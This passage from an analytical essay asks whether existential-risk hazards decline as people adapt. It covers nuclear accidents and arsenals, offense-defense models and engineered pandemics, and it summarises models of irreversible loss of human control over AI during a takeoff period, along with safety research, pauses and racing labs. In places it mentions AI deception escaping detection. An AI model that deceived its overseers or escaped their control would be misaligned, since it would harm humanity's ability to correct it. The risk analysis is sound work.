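People learned to make these technologies safer partly because accidents kept happening and were survivable. Wheatley and colleagues give examples from nuclear power. The 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain encouraged engineers to put several barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. Three Mile Island led to control-room simulators for training and new emergency procedures. Fukushima encouraged designs that can cool a reactor for a long time without mains or generator power.

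Society has to learn about an existential hazard from smaller accidents and near misses, which help only if they share causes with the largest possible event. A laboratory leak that infects one worker may reveal a faulty seal without revealing anything about a deliberate release. Unlike mechanical faults and natural hazards, attackers also learn from failed attempts and look for ways around new defences.

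Looking at technologies still in use also makes improvement seem more reliable than it is. Airlines, cars and nuclear power have long safety records because people kept using them. Hydrogen passenger airships have a shorter record because commercial service ended after the *Hindenburg* caught fire in 1937. If people tend to abandon technologies that stay dangerous, the ones that remain will mostly show falling accident rates, even if many technologies never became safer.

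The same selection happens within an industry. Suppose half of a country's reactors each have a 1% chance of an accident every year and the other half each have a 0.2% chance. Closing the more dangerous half lowers the average from 0.6% to 0.2%, although no individual reactor has become safer. The country faces less danger, but only because it could shut those reactors down. Nobody can withdraw a published method for making a dangerous pathogen in the same way.

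Finally, none of these technologies could have killed everyone. Their records include thousands of plane crashes and road deaths and a few reactor meltdowns, but nothing on the scale of an existential catastrophe.

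## When protection fails to catch up or is lost

Air travel became safer partly because investigators could study each crash and airlines could act on the findings. People may never get that opportunity with a technology that could end civilisation. Such a technology may also favour attackers, spread too quickly, or become dangerous again when people neglect their defences. In the decay formula, these problems could mean a slower rate λ, a longer lag L or a higher floor h∞, each of which would raise the total risk. The most serious possibility is that λ is negative and the hazard rises over time.

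### Disasters that leave nobody to learn

Nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, so experience won't reduce any danger that gives no warning before an existential catastrophe. The total hazard therefore won't fall below the level of these dangers, however much society learns from other failures. Suppose they make up a tenth of a 0.2% annual hazard, and the rest halves every 50 years. The chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years is then 28%, compared with 13% if the whole hazard halves at that rate.

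However, near misses and smaller accidents often give some warning, and people can sometimes work out a danger before it does any harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of the fear that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller raised it in 1942, three years before the test, and Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which correctly indicated that it would not happen.

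Biologists have also paused research to assess a danger in advance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes a pause in the first recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and a later pause in work to make lethal flu viruses spread between mammals. The DNA research resumed under stricter laboratory rules and caused no catastrophe. According to the article, this could reflect good judgement or just luck.

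Calculations can also be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not add to the explosion. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of disaster. If one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious error, and the experiment would cause a disaster in one in 100 of those cases, the actual risk is about one in 100,000. Foresight can therefore greatly lower the minimum risk, but not as far as the calculations suggest.

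### Technologies that favour attackers

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make civilisation's devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from secretly preparing illegal acts, and countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

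The hypothesis leads to an argument against decay:

1. Progress will eventually give people the means to devastate civilisation.
2. For some of these means, protection will be impossible or will take much longer to develop.
3. So unless policing and global governance change radically, the hazard will stay high however long people have to adapt.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

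- **Type 1:** mass destruction becomes easy. He imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- **Type 2a:** powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction, for example because whoever strikes first can destroy the other side's weapons.
- **Type 2b:** many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming.
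- **Type 0:** a technology has a hidden flaw that causes a disaster by accident, even though everyone involved thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

A vulnerability closes when people can afford protection that works. If no such protection is possible, the vulnerability is permanent, and Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons. The hypothesis is therefore mainly about the floor, but it also concerns the lag, because he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it.

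He also explains why partial progress may achieve little. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know how many of them it would take to cause devastation. If there are 1,000 such people, reducing them to 500 helps only if devastation requires more than 500. If the number required is equally likely to be in the ones, tens or hundreds, the chance that it exceeds 500 is about 10%.

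Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He counts an event as devastation if it kills 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade, a threshold well below existential catastrophe.

The second premise is the most doubtful. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), more investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. One of their models concerns flaws in software. If the software has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, independently of each other, the attacker can expect to know of

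A · (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them. When each finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. When each finds 50, the attacker has 25, but at 90 the number is back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. A hazard that followed this pattern would rise before it fell, so an early increase doesn't show that protection will never catch up.

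Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers one point of attack can stop attacks there, and with enough investment can cover every point. If the defender invests less, the attacker can find gaps. The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and fails otherwise.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. In a model of attacks on a warship, suppose the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Then 4% of the missiles get through on average, which is 4 out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with enough interceptors to stop them all, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

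For existential risk, whether any attack succeeds may matter more than how many do. In the software model, when both sides have found 99 of the 100 flaws, there is a 99% chance that the attacker knows the one the defender missed. If one flaw is enough for a catastrophe, equal investment hardly helps until the defender has found them all. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws.

A greater advantage for attackers doesn't always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because states then spend heavily on weapons and still fight large wars. With a greater advantage, wars are likely but tend to be smaller and quicker, though this offers little reassurance if a quick war could end civilisation.

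### When access spreads faster than protection

Even if protection keeps improving, the number of groups that can cause a catastrophe may grow faster. Suppose that this number grows at a rate of k a year, while protection reduces the chance that any one group causes a catastrophe at a rate of λ. Attackers also learn and get better tools, which raises that chance at a rate of m. The total hazard is then

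h(t) = n₀ · p₀ · e^((k + m − λ)t)

where n₀ is the number of groups at the start and p₀ is the yearly risk from each. The hazard falls only if λ is greater than k + m. If attackers don't improve, the growth in groups exactly cancels the falling risk per group when the number of groups doubles in the same time as the risk per group halves. If the number doubles faster than that, the hazard rises, so this objection is about the sign.

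Shovelain and Turchin consider a case in which the number of groups that could cause a catastrophe doubles every two years. Suppose there are 100 groups at first, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one each year. Without protection, catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 16 years. If the risk per group halves every nine years, as fast as the risk of flying did, that point comes after about 19 years. Protection that improves as quickly as aviation safety delays it by only three or four years.

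One formula in Shovelain and Turchin's draft overstates the risk because it multiplies the latest number of groups by all the years elapsed, so the figures above add up the hazard over time instead. But access could spread faster than they assume in that case. They note that, with wealth distributed as in the United States, halving a technology's price roughly triples the number of people who can afford it. If the price halves every two years, that number doubles about every 15 months.

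The number of groups can't grow forever, and protection can catch up once it stops growing, but that may be too late. If the number of groups levels off at about 1,000 times its starting value, the hazard peaks after 20 years at about 22% a year and then halves every nine years. A decay term describes this decline perfectly, but the chance of catastrophe over all time is still about 97%.

Shovelain and Turchin suggest that smaller catastrophes might stop technological progress before larger ones become possible. But if the number of groups grows very quickly, many smaller catastrophes could happen at once and add up to a global one.

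Limiting access is a better answer. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone else, so laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. Access to nuclear weapons has spread slowly, partly because of treaties and partly because the material for a bomb is hard to produce. The number of nuclear-armed states grew from one in 1945 to nine today, doubling about every 25 years on average. Protection is much more likely to keep up with that rate than with a doubling every two years.

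### Protection that wears out

Most protection needs people to maintain it, and people are less willing to pay for upkeep after a long period of safety. A declining hazard can therefore level off or rise again.

Suppose safety spending would halve a 0.2% annual hazard every 50 years, but existing protection wears out at 1% a year. We can measure protection by how many times it has halved the hazard. Spending adds a fiftieth of a halving each year, and wear removes a hundredth of the total. The two balance at two halvings, so the hazard never falls below 0.05%. The chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years is 45%, compared with 13% if nothing wears out. If governments then stop spending, half of the protection wears out in 69 years and the hazard doubles to 0.1%.

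People may also respond to better protection by taking more risks, which economists call *risk compensation*. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously. American road deaths per mile fell at nearly the same pace before and after the 1966 safety law. This is compatible with his view but doesn't prove it, because the decline might have slowed without the law.

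People usually undo only part of an improvement. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes drivers who buy more efficient cars and then drive further, which cancels up to a third of the fuel savings. If people undid a third of every improvement in safety, a half-life of 50 years would become 75, and the all-time chance of catastrophe would rise from 13% to 19%. Risk compensation therefore mostly slows the decay. It makes the hazard rise only if people undo more than the whole improvement. People also can't react to protection they don't notice, such as a more reliable lock inside a warhead.

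In complex systems, safety measures can create new ways to fail. For example, the United States once kept some nuclear bombers in the air at all times so they would survive a surprise attack. Bostrom notes that this made an accidental or unauthorised attack more likely. Perrow argues that "normal accidents" are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, so that one failure causes others before operators can intervene.

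Extra layers of protection also help less if one event can disable them all. Suppose a system has three barriers, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one emergency in a million. But if one emergency in 10,000 is an earthquake that destroys all three, the risk is about 100 times as high. Adding a fourth barrier that the earthquake also destroys would barely reduce it. On Perrow's view, more safety equipment therefore can't reduce the hazard below a certain level.

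*Social Control of Technological Risks* replies that civil aviation and nuclear power have been much safer than such theories led people to expect. Both have several layers of protection, highly trained operators and broad political support for strict safety rules. Nuclear hazards are also concentrated in relatively few places, and aviation relies on highly standardised designs. The reply is weaker for a technology that many small groups can use without supervision.

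### Control that comes too late

The British historian of science David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Early on, people don't know enough about its harms to choose the right rules. By the time they know more, companies and users depend on the technology and resist control. Society may therefore never have both the knowledge and the power to act at the same time.

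The dilemma mainly concerns the lag before the hazard starts to fall. In the example with a 50-year half-life and no floor, if resistance delays that fall by a century, the all-time chance of catastrophe rises from 13% to 29%.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that history refutes the strongest form of the dilemma. A new technology can cause harm in a familiar way, so regulators may know what to do from the start. Even when they act late, they often catch up. Tighter rules cut American deaths from the air pollution of coal-fired power stations from an estimated 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. This decline has a half-life of about seven years, but it came more than a century after the first such power stations opened.

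The article finds that control takes longer when scientists have to discover a new way that a technology causes harm, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It also finds that control is harder when the danger depends on how people choose to use a technology, or when one name, such as "synthetic biology" or "AI", covers many different activities.

Knowing about a harm isn't enough to protect against it either. Scientists had shown that greenhouse gases could cause serious warming two or three decades before governments put climate change on their agenda. The article also cites the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that when nobody knows how many fish it is safe to catch, political pressure favours the optimistic estimates.

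Protection that catches up late is a success only if the earlier damage is reversible. The article makes this point about the environment, and it matters even more for existential risk. Regulators could still clean up power stations after a century of pollution, whereas human extinction would leave no one to introduce better rules.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

Nuclear weapons are the longest test of whether people adapt to a technology that could destroy civilisation. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, updated for 2026) estimates that the number of warheads fell from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. On average, the number halved about every 16 years.

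The risk of a deliberate first strike probably fell earlier. Bostrom notes that many nuclear strategists date stability between the superpowers to the mid-1960s. By then each side could strike back even after a surprise attack, especially with missiles on submarines that the other side couldn't find. Before that, American war planners were much more inclined towards striking first in a crisis. If this is right, an important form of protection arrived about 20 years after the first bombs.

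Several false alarms since then show how an accidental war could have started:

- **November 1979:** data from a training exercise entered the live American warning system and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found no missiles.
- **June 1980:** a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show incoming missiles that didn't exist.
- **September 1983:** a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more.
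- **January 1995:** Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from a submarine, and President Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase.

These cases support both sides. In each, people found the mistake in time, and the Americans later built a separate facility for testing their warning software. The best-known false alarms are also more than 30 years old, which is what we would expect if warning systems had improved. But historians learned about many Cold War incidents only after governments opened archives and officials retired, so we may know of fewer incidents from recent decades because the records are still secret.

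The fall in warheads is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fewer warheads reduce the damage a war could do, but they don't necessarily make war less likely. Most of the cuts came in the 1990s. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook on armaments, the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number in military stockpiles rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745, although part of the increase comes from a new estimate of Russia's forces. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that stockpiles have now risen for nine years in a row.

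Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 in 2025 and expect it to keep growing. They also expect the world to start adding new warheads faster than it dismantles old ones, perhaps soon. All nine nuclear-armed states appear to intend to keep their weapons indefinitely, which makes a floor of zero for the risk hard to justify.

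Arms control has also weakened. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. The two countries also stopped exchanging public data on their deployed forces in 2023. The treaty was therefore providing less protection for years before it expired in February 2026.

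No treaty has replaced it. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported at the end of September that negotiations had not begun and that the Kremlin expected them to take a long time. President Trump wants any new agreement to include China, which says it is too early to take part.

When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). If they act on this agreement, the hazard may fall again, but a declaration alone doesn't allow inspectors to count warheads.

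The record doesn't fit a single rate of decay. The hazard probably fell when both sides became able to strike back, and again when the Cold War ended. The growth of usable stockpiles and the loss of inspections suggest it may now be rising. New technology could also undo earlier progress, for example by making submarines easy to track.

A change of direction like this can make a forecast much too optimistic. Suppose an annual hazard of 0.2% halves every 15 years for 30 years, falling to 0.05%. A modeller who expects the decline to continue would put the all-time chance of catastrophe at about 4%. If the hazard instead starts to double every 50 years, the cumulative chance reaches 13% by year 130, when the hazard is back to 0.2%, and 25% by year 180.

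## AI models in which safety research lowers the hazard

The hazard from nuclear weapons seems to have depended more on what people did than on how much time had passed. Li Gan makes a similar assumption in four 2026 papers that model advanced AI. In them, the hazard at any given level of capability falls only as people learn how to make AI systems safer. The papers share the same core equations and starting numbers, so they explore one scenario and do not confirm one another.

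### How safety knowledge enters the model

The model covers a *takeoff period*. It starts when an AI system can fully automate software engineering and ends when one outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard per month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed) · e^(−S)

State hazard is the state risk per month from the models in use. Step hazard is the transition risk per unit of capability gained, and speed is the number of units gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for testing models or making them pursue the goals their developers intend.

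In Gan's main scenario, a lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, which adds 0.0861 to S every month, or 1.03 a year. Since e^(−1.03) is 0.36, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would otherwise have been. A second year cuts it to 13%. For a model of fixed capability, the hazard halves about every eight months.

A lab that keeps its safety share constant adds the same amount to S every month, so in practice the hazard falls much as it would if it decayed with time. The lab can speed up this decline only by a limited amount. At the usual share, half of the learning comes from studying models the lab has already released, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share. If the lab moved all its computing power into safety research, it would have 20 times as much for that research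 but would learn only 2.7 times as fast, and the half-life would be 2.9 months.

As AI systems become more dangerous over a full-speed takeoff period, the hazard would rise about 1,200-fold without safety knowledge, from 0.0047 to 5.6 a month. Safety research limits the final hazard to 1.2 a month, which is still about 250 times the starting level. People living through this period would see the danger grow every month, even though the research was working as the model assumes.

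### Where the numbers come from

At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the cumulative hazard is −ln(0.25), or about 1.386. Gan splits this equally between state hazard and step hazard, about 0.693 each. Either alone would mean a 50% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest and progress is fastest.

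The 75% is a judgement that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and treats as the upper end of a range. He also cites much lower estimates, although they answer somewhat different questions. The group Samotsvety forecast a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5% to 10%.

The figure of 1.03 a year also rests on a judgement. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of independent risk assessments and government limits would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, then calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to give 40%. If the guess had been 60%, the same method would give 0.44 units of knowledge per year of research, and a year of research would reduce later hazard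 to 64% of its previous level instead of 36%.

The assumption that danger ends with the takeoff period has an even larger effect. On the full-speed path, the state hazard at that point is about 0.6 a month. If a tenth of it remained and then halved every eight months, it would add 0.69 to the cumulative hazard and raise the overall chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 88%. If all of it remained, humanity's chance of survival would be about 1 in 4,000, even with the same eight-month half-life.

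### What a pause does

During a pause only state hazard remains, and it falls as researchers learn more about the models already in use.

Gan calibrates his model with a 12-month pause. State hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard during the pause, while the knowledge gained reduces the hazard after it from 1.386 to 0.493. The total is then 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe. If the lab also moves its capability research into safety during the pause, the chance falls to 15%.

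A pause helps less the later it starts. If the lab afterwards resumes the same development path, a short pause lowers the total risk when

knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead > current state hazard

At the start, the left side is 0.0861 × 1.386, or 0.119, and the right side is 0.002. The two become equal by month 15.9. After that, a pause at the usual level of safety research makes catastrophe more likely, because the current models are already very dangerous and too little of the takeoff period remains for new knowledge to make up for the extra exposure.

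### What the model implies for policy

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee that the monthly hazard stays below a limit while delaying AI development by no more than a year. The limit is about 0.05 a month for three companies combined. Without protection, the final model's state hazard is 57 times that limit, so S must reach at least 4.05. This takes at least 17.2 of the regulator's 30 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety research. If that research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can guarantee both.

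Gan finds a policy that works when productivity is 69% or higher. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research while its stock of computing power quadruples. It then follows the original development path a year late, using an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half. Everything left over goes to safety. At 69% productivity, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers receive no service until month 30, which would be hard for a company to accept.

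*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers a cheaper option, in which customers give up some computing power for safety research without delaying AI development. If customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the more optimistic case. The lab should do more of the extra research early, because knowledge gained earlier protects against more of the future hazard.

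Competition makes restraint harder. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months. If a common rule limited the computing power each could use for capability research, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. By month 69, ordinary safety research has raised S to 5.9, which cuts the hazard of the final models to 0.3% of its unprotected level, compared with 21% at month 18.

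Each lab wants to go faster than this because it could win the commercial lead while bearing only part of the added danger. If all three had to put a quarter of their computing power into safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would be 54%. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before, because it covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

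*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to two rival countries. A 12-month pause by both, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's AI. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country has finished, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

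The time available for learning may also run out. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development would catch up with its rival. In the example, catching up takes 12 months if the country resumes at the start of the pause and 5.7 months if it resumes two years later. The countries therefore need more monitoring to deter cheating as the pause continues, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so the 19 months is not a forecast.

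### When research achieves little

If safety research produces no knowledge, slower development usually raises the risk of catastrophe, because it adds state hazard without removing any steps. In the scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%. Requiring labs to do their research with older models raises it to about 92%, because most of the delay then comes late, when state hazard is highest.

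An early pause can still help a little even if nobody learns anything during it. Computing power doubles every six months while the lab waits, so the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, but a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises it. This result assumes that doubling the speed of development only doubles the step hazard per month. If the hazard rises more steeply, catching up quickly could cancel the benefit.

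Whether slowing down is protective or harmful therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which no one has measured. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this grounds for optimism, but not an estimate that a regulator could use.

### Adaptation outside the laboratory

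Safety research makes the AI system itself less dangerous. Society can also reduce the harm a given system does, which Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation. They think adaptation will matter more as controls on developers become harder to enforce. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing power in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

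Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle with three steps:

1. People identify a risk and assess it.
2. They look for possible responses and compare them.
3. They put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work.

The cycle then starts again with whatever risk remains. *Resilience* is a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. In the decay formula, the lag L is the time the first round takes, and the share of the remaining risk that each later round removes determines the rate λ.

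Any step can delay the rest. Society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its harm. Bernardi and colleagues expect the first step to be harder for AI than for smoking, because AI often contributes to harm indirectly. They also warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage could be permanent.

Their framework extends to loss of control, the catastrophe in Gan's model. Governments could keep AI out of high-stakes decisions until it has proved trustworthy (avoidance), require human approval for the most important ones (defence), or remove harmful AI systems from positions of power (remedy). Remedy works only while people can still remove the systems, so for this risk society has to rely mainly on avoidance and defence.

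There is little evidence yet on how well such measures work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested". The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measurable indicators of how well a society could cope with shocks from advanced AI, which could show whether one country is better prepared than another. A modeller would still need to know how much a given improvement in preparedness lowers the hazard, which is as uncertain as how much safety research lowers it.

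### How much warning society gets

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available. The buffer exists because the first model with a given ability is expensive to train, and usually private, while the cost of matching it falls quickly. The buffer can begin before the capability appears, once developers can clearly forecast it.

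Toner suggests using this buffer to train the operators of power grids and other vital services, build new defensive tools into common software, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Society can lengthen it by forecasting capabilities earlier or by delaying their wide release. She supports modest delays, but thinks trying to block access permanently would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

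Estimates of the buffer's length differ. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. More recently, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, put the gap between the most advanced and the publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. They count capabilities as publicly available if people can get them through paid access to the leading models or through *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

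The two figures have different end points. The shorter estimate applies to a group that can rent servers, because it needs only a capable model that it can download. An amateur with one computer may have to wait for the cheap version. Both estimates describe AI in general, so the gap for a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, could be longer or shorter.

Suppose society needs 18 months from the first clear warning to build a defence. If the capability spreads 24 months after the warning, the defence is ready in time, but if it spreads after four months, society is exposed for 14 months. If forecasters give the warning a year earlier, that exposure drops to two months, so good forecasts could matter more than any delay that developers would accept.

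Gan's paper on agreements suggests that halting the most advanced development would also lengthen the buffer. In his scenario, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first, the follower gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries, but it has fewer left to copy as it catches up. Developers of open-weight models may depend on the leading labs in a similar way, though Gan's figures describe rival countries and are based on judgements.

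### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan first made their case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay better known for predicting that AI will change the economy slowly, because companies need time to build products and reorganise their work. Their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can make better use of a new capability than attackers can. They don't claim that slow economic change protects anyone from misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company.

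Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. Automated tools that anyone can download have long been far better than people at finding flaws in software. Defenders made these tools a standard part of their work, helped by having better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the internet's early years were much worse, when for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites and computer worms did billions of dollars of damage.

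Someone who has learned from an AI system how to make a pathogen for a biological attack still has to obtain materials and equipment and acquire practical skill. Society can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, and these measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience measures to restrictions on access because a single technical breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions. They are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify extraordinary restrictions because it can produce dangers that even its developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals and power grids are at risk, and that governments have done little to protect them. They blame slow policymaking, since resilience requires many public bodies to act, while a ban on a product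 requires only one.

Software security is good evidence for resilience only where people can repair the damage. Companies hit by a worm could do so, but that might not be possible after an engineered pandemic. Software security also provides little evidence about AI systems that act against human interests. Toner limits her argument to misuse because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

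### When capability keeps rising

The main objection to all these forms of adaptation is that AI keeps changing while people adapt to it. Defences that stop attacks by today's models may fail against next year's, and a test that detects deception in one model may miss it in a stronger one.

Gan includes a version of this problem, in which safety knowledge loses value as capability advances. If half of it is lost over the takeoff period, a 12-month pause at the start, with capability research moved into safety, leaves about a 31% chance of catastrophe, compared with 15% if none is lost. If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive by the end, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only about three percentage points more than pausing at the start.

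Cutting the final model's state hazard to that of the first model takes about 7.1 units of safety knowledge. Even if no knowledge fades, acquiring that much would take nearly seven years at the usual 5% share of computing power, or 30 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Both are longer than the full-speed takeoff period, which lasts 18 months.

Each time a new dangerous capability appears, society has to build a defence before the capability spreads. Suppose one appears every year, spreads after four months, and takes 18 months to defend against perfectly. Each capability is then unprotected for 14 months, so on average about 1.2 are unprotected at any time. If each adds 0.2% a year to the hazard while it is unprotected, the total hazard averages 0.23% a year for as long as new capabilities keep arriving. If they arrive every six months, the total doubles. The total falls to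 zero only if society builds each defence within the four months before the capability spreads.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders use frontier AI systems to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with older, widely available systems. This advantage lasts only until comparable systems become widely available, and hospitals or small utilities have to install the fixes before then. Toner accepts that this approach can work in some cases but treats it as one part of a wider effort.

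Another reply is to choose defences that don't depend on how capable the attacker's model is. Protective equipment and broad-spectrum antivirals could work against many pathogens, including some that a future model might help design. For loss of control, the equivalent would be safety methods that still work on much stronger models. According to Gan, regulators most need to measure how productive safety research is and how much of the resulting knowledge carries over to stronger models.

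## Forecasts of civilisation's lifetime and of engineered pandemics, with and without decay

Protection can improve in Gan's models, but several well-known forecasts of catastrophe have no decay term. We can add one to each and see how much the result changes.

### When many people could end civilisation

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models how long a civilisation lasts once many people have the means to end it. The result depends on E, the number of actors (people, groups or states) with such means, and P, the chance that a given actor uses them in any one year, on purpose or by accident. He assumes that actors behave independently and that the first use ends civilisation. His main concern is biotechnology, but the mathematics applies to any technology that gives many actors this ability. He counts a civilisation as ended when it can no longer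 send signals to other stars, so permanent collapse counts as well as extinction.

The chance of lasting y years is

(1 − P)^(E · y)

When P is small, this is the same as a constant hazard of E · P a year, so the median lifetime of such civilisations is about 0.7/(E · P) years.

Sotos sets E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To gauge how much biotechnology might raise it, he counted the people who had published scientific articles on genetic techniques over eight years, and found more than 1.5 million, about 180,000 of whom had written at least five. Far fewer people can engineer organisms today, but he thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. In his most worrying scenario, about a million hospital staff design genetic treatments as part of their normal work. If E is a million and P is one in a billion, the hazard is 0.1% a year and the median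 lifetime is about 700 years. Nobody has measured P, and Sotos considers one in a billion optimistic.

If this hazard halves every 50 years, with no lag and no floor, the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.001 × 50/0.693, or 0.072, so the chance that the civilisation ever ends is about 7%. There is no longer a finite median lifetime, because 93% of these civilisations survive for ever.

A slower decay could bring the median back. Exactly half of the civilisations survive for ever when the total cumulative hazard is 0.693. If the half-life is T years, this happens when

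E · P · T/0.693 = 0.693

or T = 0.48/(E · P). In the example, T is 480 years, so any half-life shorter than that leaves most civilisations surviving for ever. The threshold is always about seven-tenths of the median lifetime under a constant hazard. If P were 1 in 10 million instead, the median lifetime would be 7 years, and the half-life would have to be under 5 years. Even airline safety, with its nine-year half-life, did not improve that fast.

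As in the earlier examples, decay makes little difference at first. With it, the chance of catastrophe reaches 1% after 11 years instead of 10. Sotos's advice to develop defences alongside the treatments that could be misused therefore holds with or without decay.

### More actors and better defences

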